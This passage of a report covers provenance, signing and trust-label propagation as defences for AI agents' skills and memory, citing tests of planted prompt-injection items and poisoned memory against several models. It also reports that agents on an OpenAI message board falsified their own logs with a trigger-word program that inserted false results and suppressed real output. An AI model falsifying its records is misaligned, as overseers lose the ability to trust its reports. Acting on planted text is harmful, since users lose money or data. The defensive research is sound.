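Skill registries have been slow to adopt any of this. In March 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) still listed a signing system for them as future work. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a design in which the scaffold checks each skill against a locked list of approved signers before reading any outside content. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) goes further by tying an agent's access to a certificate that lists its model version and the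 hash of every skill. Any change to a skill cuts off the agent's access until someone issues a new certificate. This would block an agent whose skill had been secretly altered, but also one that had just corrected a skill.

### Trust labels on summaries

Signatures work less well for memory, because agents rewrite what they read. Suppose an agent reads two notes from its user and a web page by an unknown author, then saves a summary. The agent's signature on the summary is genuine even if the most important sentence came from an attacker.

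The usual answer is to pass on the lowest trust label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states the rule that anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. With 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted:

trust of summary = min(trust of note 1, trust of note 2, trust of web page) = min(1, 1, 0) = 0

The agent may still use the summary to answer a question, but the scaffold won't accept it as grounds for a payment. If another agent later combines it with five trusted notes, the result is untrusted too. The label has to be added when the agent writes the entry, since the new wording may hold no trace of the web page. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a machine-checked proof that defences need this step when attackers get agents to reword their text.

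*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) presents a memory system that signs every entry and records its writer, a hash of the original source, its trust level, the earlier entries it came from and how strongly each one influenced it. The system blocks sensitive actions that depend on an entry with an untrusted ancestor. In a scripted test without a live model, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, and the full system stopped all three. Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking attacks with OpenAI's Codex. Only one succeeded without a defence, so they made the setup deliberately vulnerable. All six then succeeded without a defence or with signatures alone, and none succeeded with the full system.

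A simpler approach would be to show agents the labels and rely on them to be careful. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, compared this with enforcement by the scaffold. Six models worked as an office assistant for 60 simulated sessions, with 150 planted items per model. Separate runs without an attacker measured how often the assistant completed a request correctly without involving the user. Each cell gives the percentages with no defence, with labels shown and with labels enforced:

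| Model | Planted items that succeeded | Requests completed correctly without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 / 67 / 5 | 100 / 93 / 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 75 / 86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 / 1 / 0 | 95 / 82 / 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 / 15 / 0 | 98 / 90 / 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 70 / 86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 / 1 / 0 | 89 / 75 / 86 |

Showing the labels was almost enough for four of the six models, but clearly not for the other two. When only untrusted entries were available, Llama acted on them in 347 of 349 cases. An operator who may change models later would be safer enforcing the labels than only showing them. The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than these figures suggest.

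### When nearly everything becomes untrusted

The lowest-trust rule can only lower a file's trust label, so repeated summarizing can leave nearly every file labeled untrusted, and the label then no longer helps anyone decide what to use. Suppose 5% of sources are untrusted and each summary draws on ten sources chosen at random. About 40% of the summaries will be untrusted. If an agent then condenses ten summaries with no sources in common, the result has a 99.4% chance of being untrusted.

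In Motwani's results, four of the models completed fewer ordinary requests unaided when they only saw the labels than when the scaffold enforced them. Without enforcement, the memory system merged the user's statements with untrusted entries. The merged entry took the lowest trust and the earliest expiry date, so careful models kept asking for details the user had already given. With enforcement, the system never merged trusted entries with untrusted ones, so the user had to confirm each outside fact only once.

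Keeping entries apart reduces the problem but can't remove it. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated multi-agent systems and found that how the agents were connected and which agents had which tools strongly affected how far labels spread. No design fully prevented the loss of usefulness.

Ouyang and Hou try to limit how far the label spreads by ignoring weak influences, so that one irrelevant web page doesn't taint a whole summary. The threshold is hard to set. In one test, the estimated influence started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each rewriting. A threshold of 0.30 looked safe for one step, but five steps required 0.10, which would also taint more harmless entries. With a higher threshold, an attacker could remove the label by having the text summarized enough times.

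The remaining option is to let somebody raise a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this endorsement, a controlled exception that lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. For example, if a supplier changes its bank account, the user can confirm the new number. The protection then depends on how carefully the user checks. In Motwani's test, planted items succeeded 15% of the time with Llama when the simulated user approved half of the bad requests, and never when the user approved none.

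### Tracing 100 messages to their writers

The OpenAI agents' message board had no convenient record of which agent wrote each message, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct one. They picked 100 messages at random and had an AI analyst search about 1,300 records of agent runs for the action that wrote each one. The analyst found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found only an agent that had probably written the message or a script that had posted it, and it couldn't trace the last one.

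The tracing worked only because the investigators had the records of nearly every agent involved. On an earlier visit they had about 285 records and could identify the writers of only 3 of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. A more detailed search by OpenAI raised that to 6. The tracing also needed a copy of the board and a full log of each agent's reasoning and commands. Those logs had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from when agents had checked a clock. The tracing was a small part of the investigation, which used about $400,000 of computing credits in total.

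Even then, some records ended early, and some lost a stretch of activity when an agent's environment restarted. One agent found messages it had written but didn't remember sending.

The names on the messages were only a partial guide, because the agents had chosen them. For a while, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, but it was part of two agents' names. The credential that many agents shared in the earlier weeks would have been no better, because when hundreds of agents use the same credential, a server can record that one of them uploaded a file but not which one. A shared signing key has the same flaw. If each run had its own short-lived credential and the server logged it with every write, investigators could find a writer with one lookup instead of searching through 1,300 records.

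That log has to be stored where the agents can't reach it, because the agents on the board falsified parts of their own records. A background program waited for a command that contained a chosen trigger word, then inserted a false result. Later versions suppressed the real output completely. Kainan and Hershman also recommend keeping session logs out of agents' reach. Signing a log after it has been falsified would only preserve the false version.

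### Accurate records of harmful files

Provenance shows where a file came from, not whether it is safe. A record can have a valid signature and still be false or incomplete, as Kainan and Hershman acknowledge. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) points out that even with signing, an attacker could steal a key or an insider could sign a harmful skill. The insider would at least have signed a list of the permissions the skill needed, which would help investigators afterwards.

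A file can be harmful even when its author is honest. The 315 skills with exploitable code on ClawHub came from authors who seem to have meant well, and signatures would not have removed any of the flaws. PHASEONE10841's successor had a dossier from a known author and still inherited the mistake about the scorer. Poisoned entries like those in the MemPoison benchmark by Gao and colleagues could each have an accurate record of its origin and still do harm once an agent combines them or encounters the right trigger.

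Good records are most useful after someone discovers the harm. In Motwani's enforced version, withdrawing a source also removes everything it influenced, provided the agent kept the link to the source when it took notes. If the web page in the earlier example turns out to be false, the operator can find the summary only if the summary's record still lists the page.
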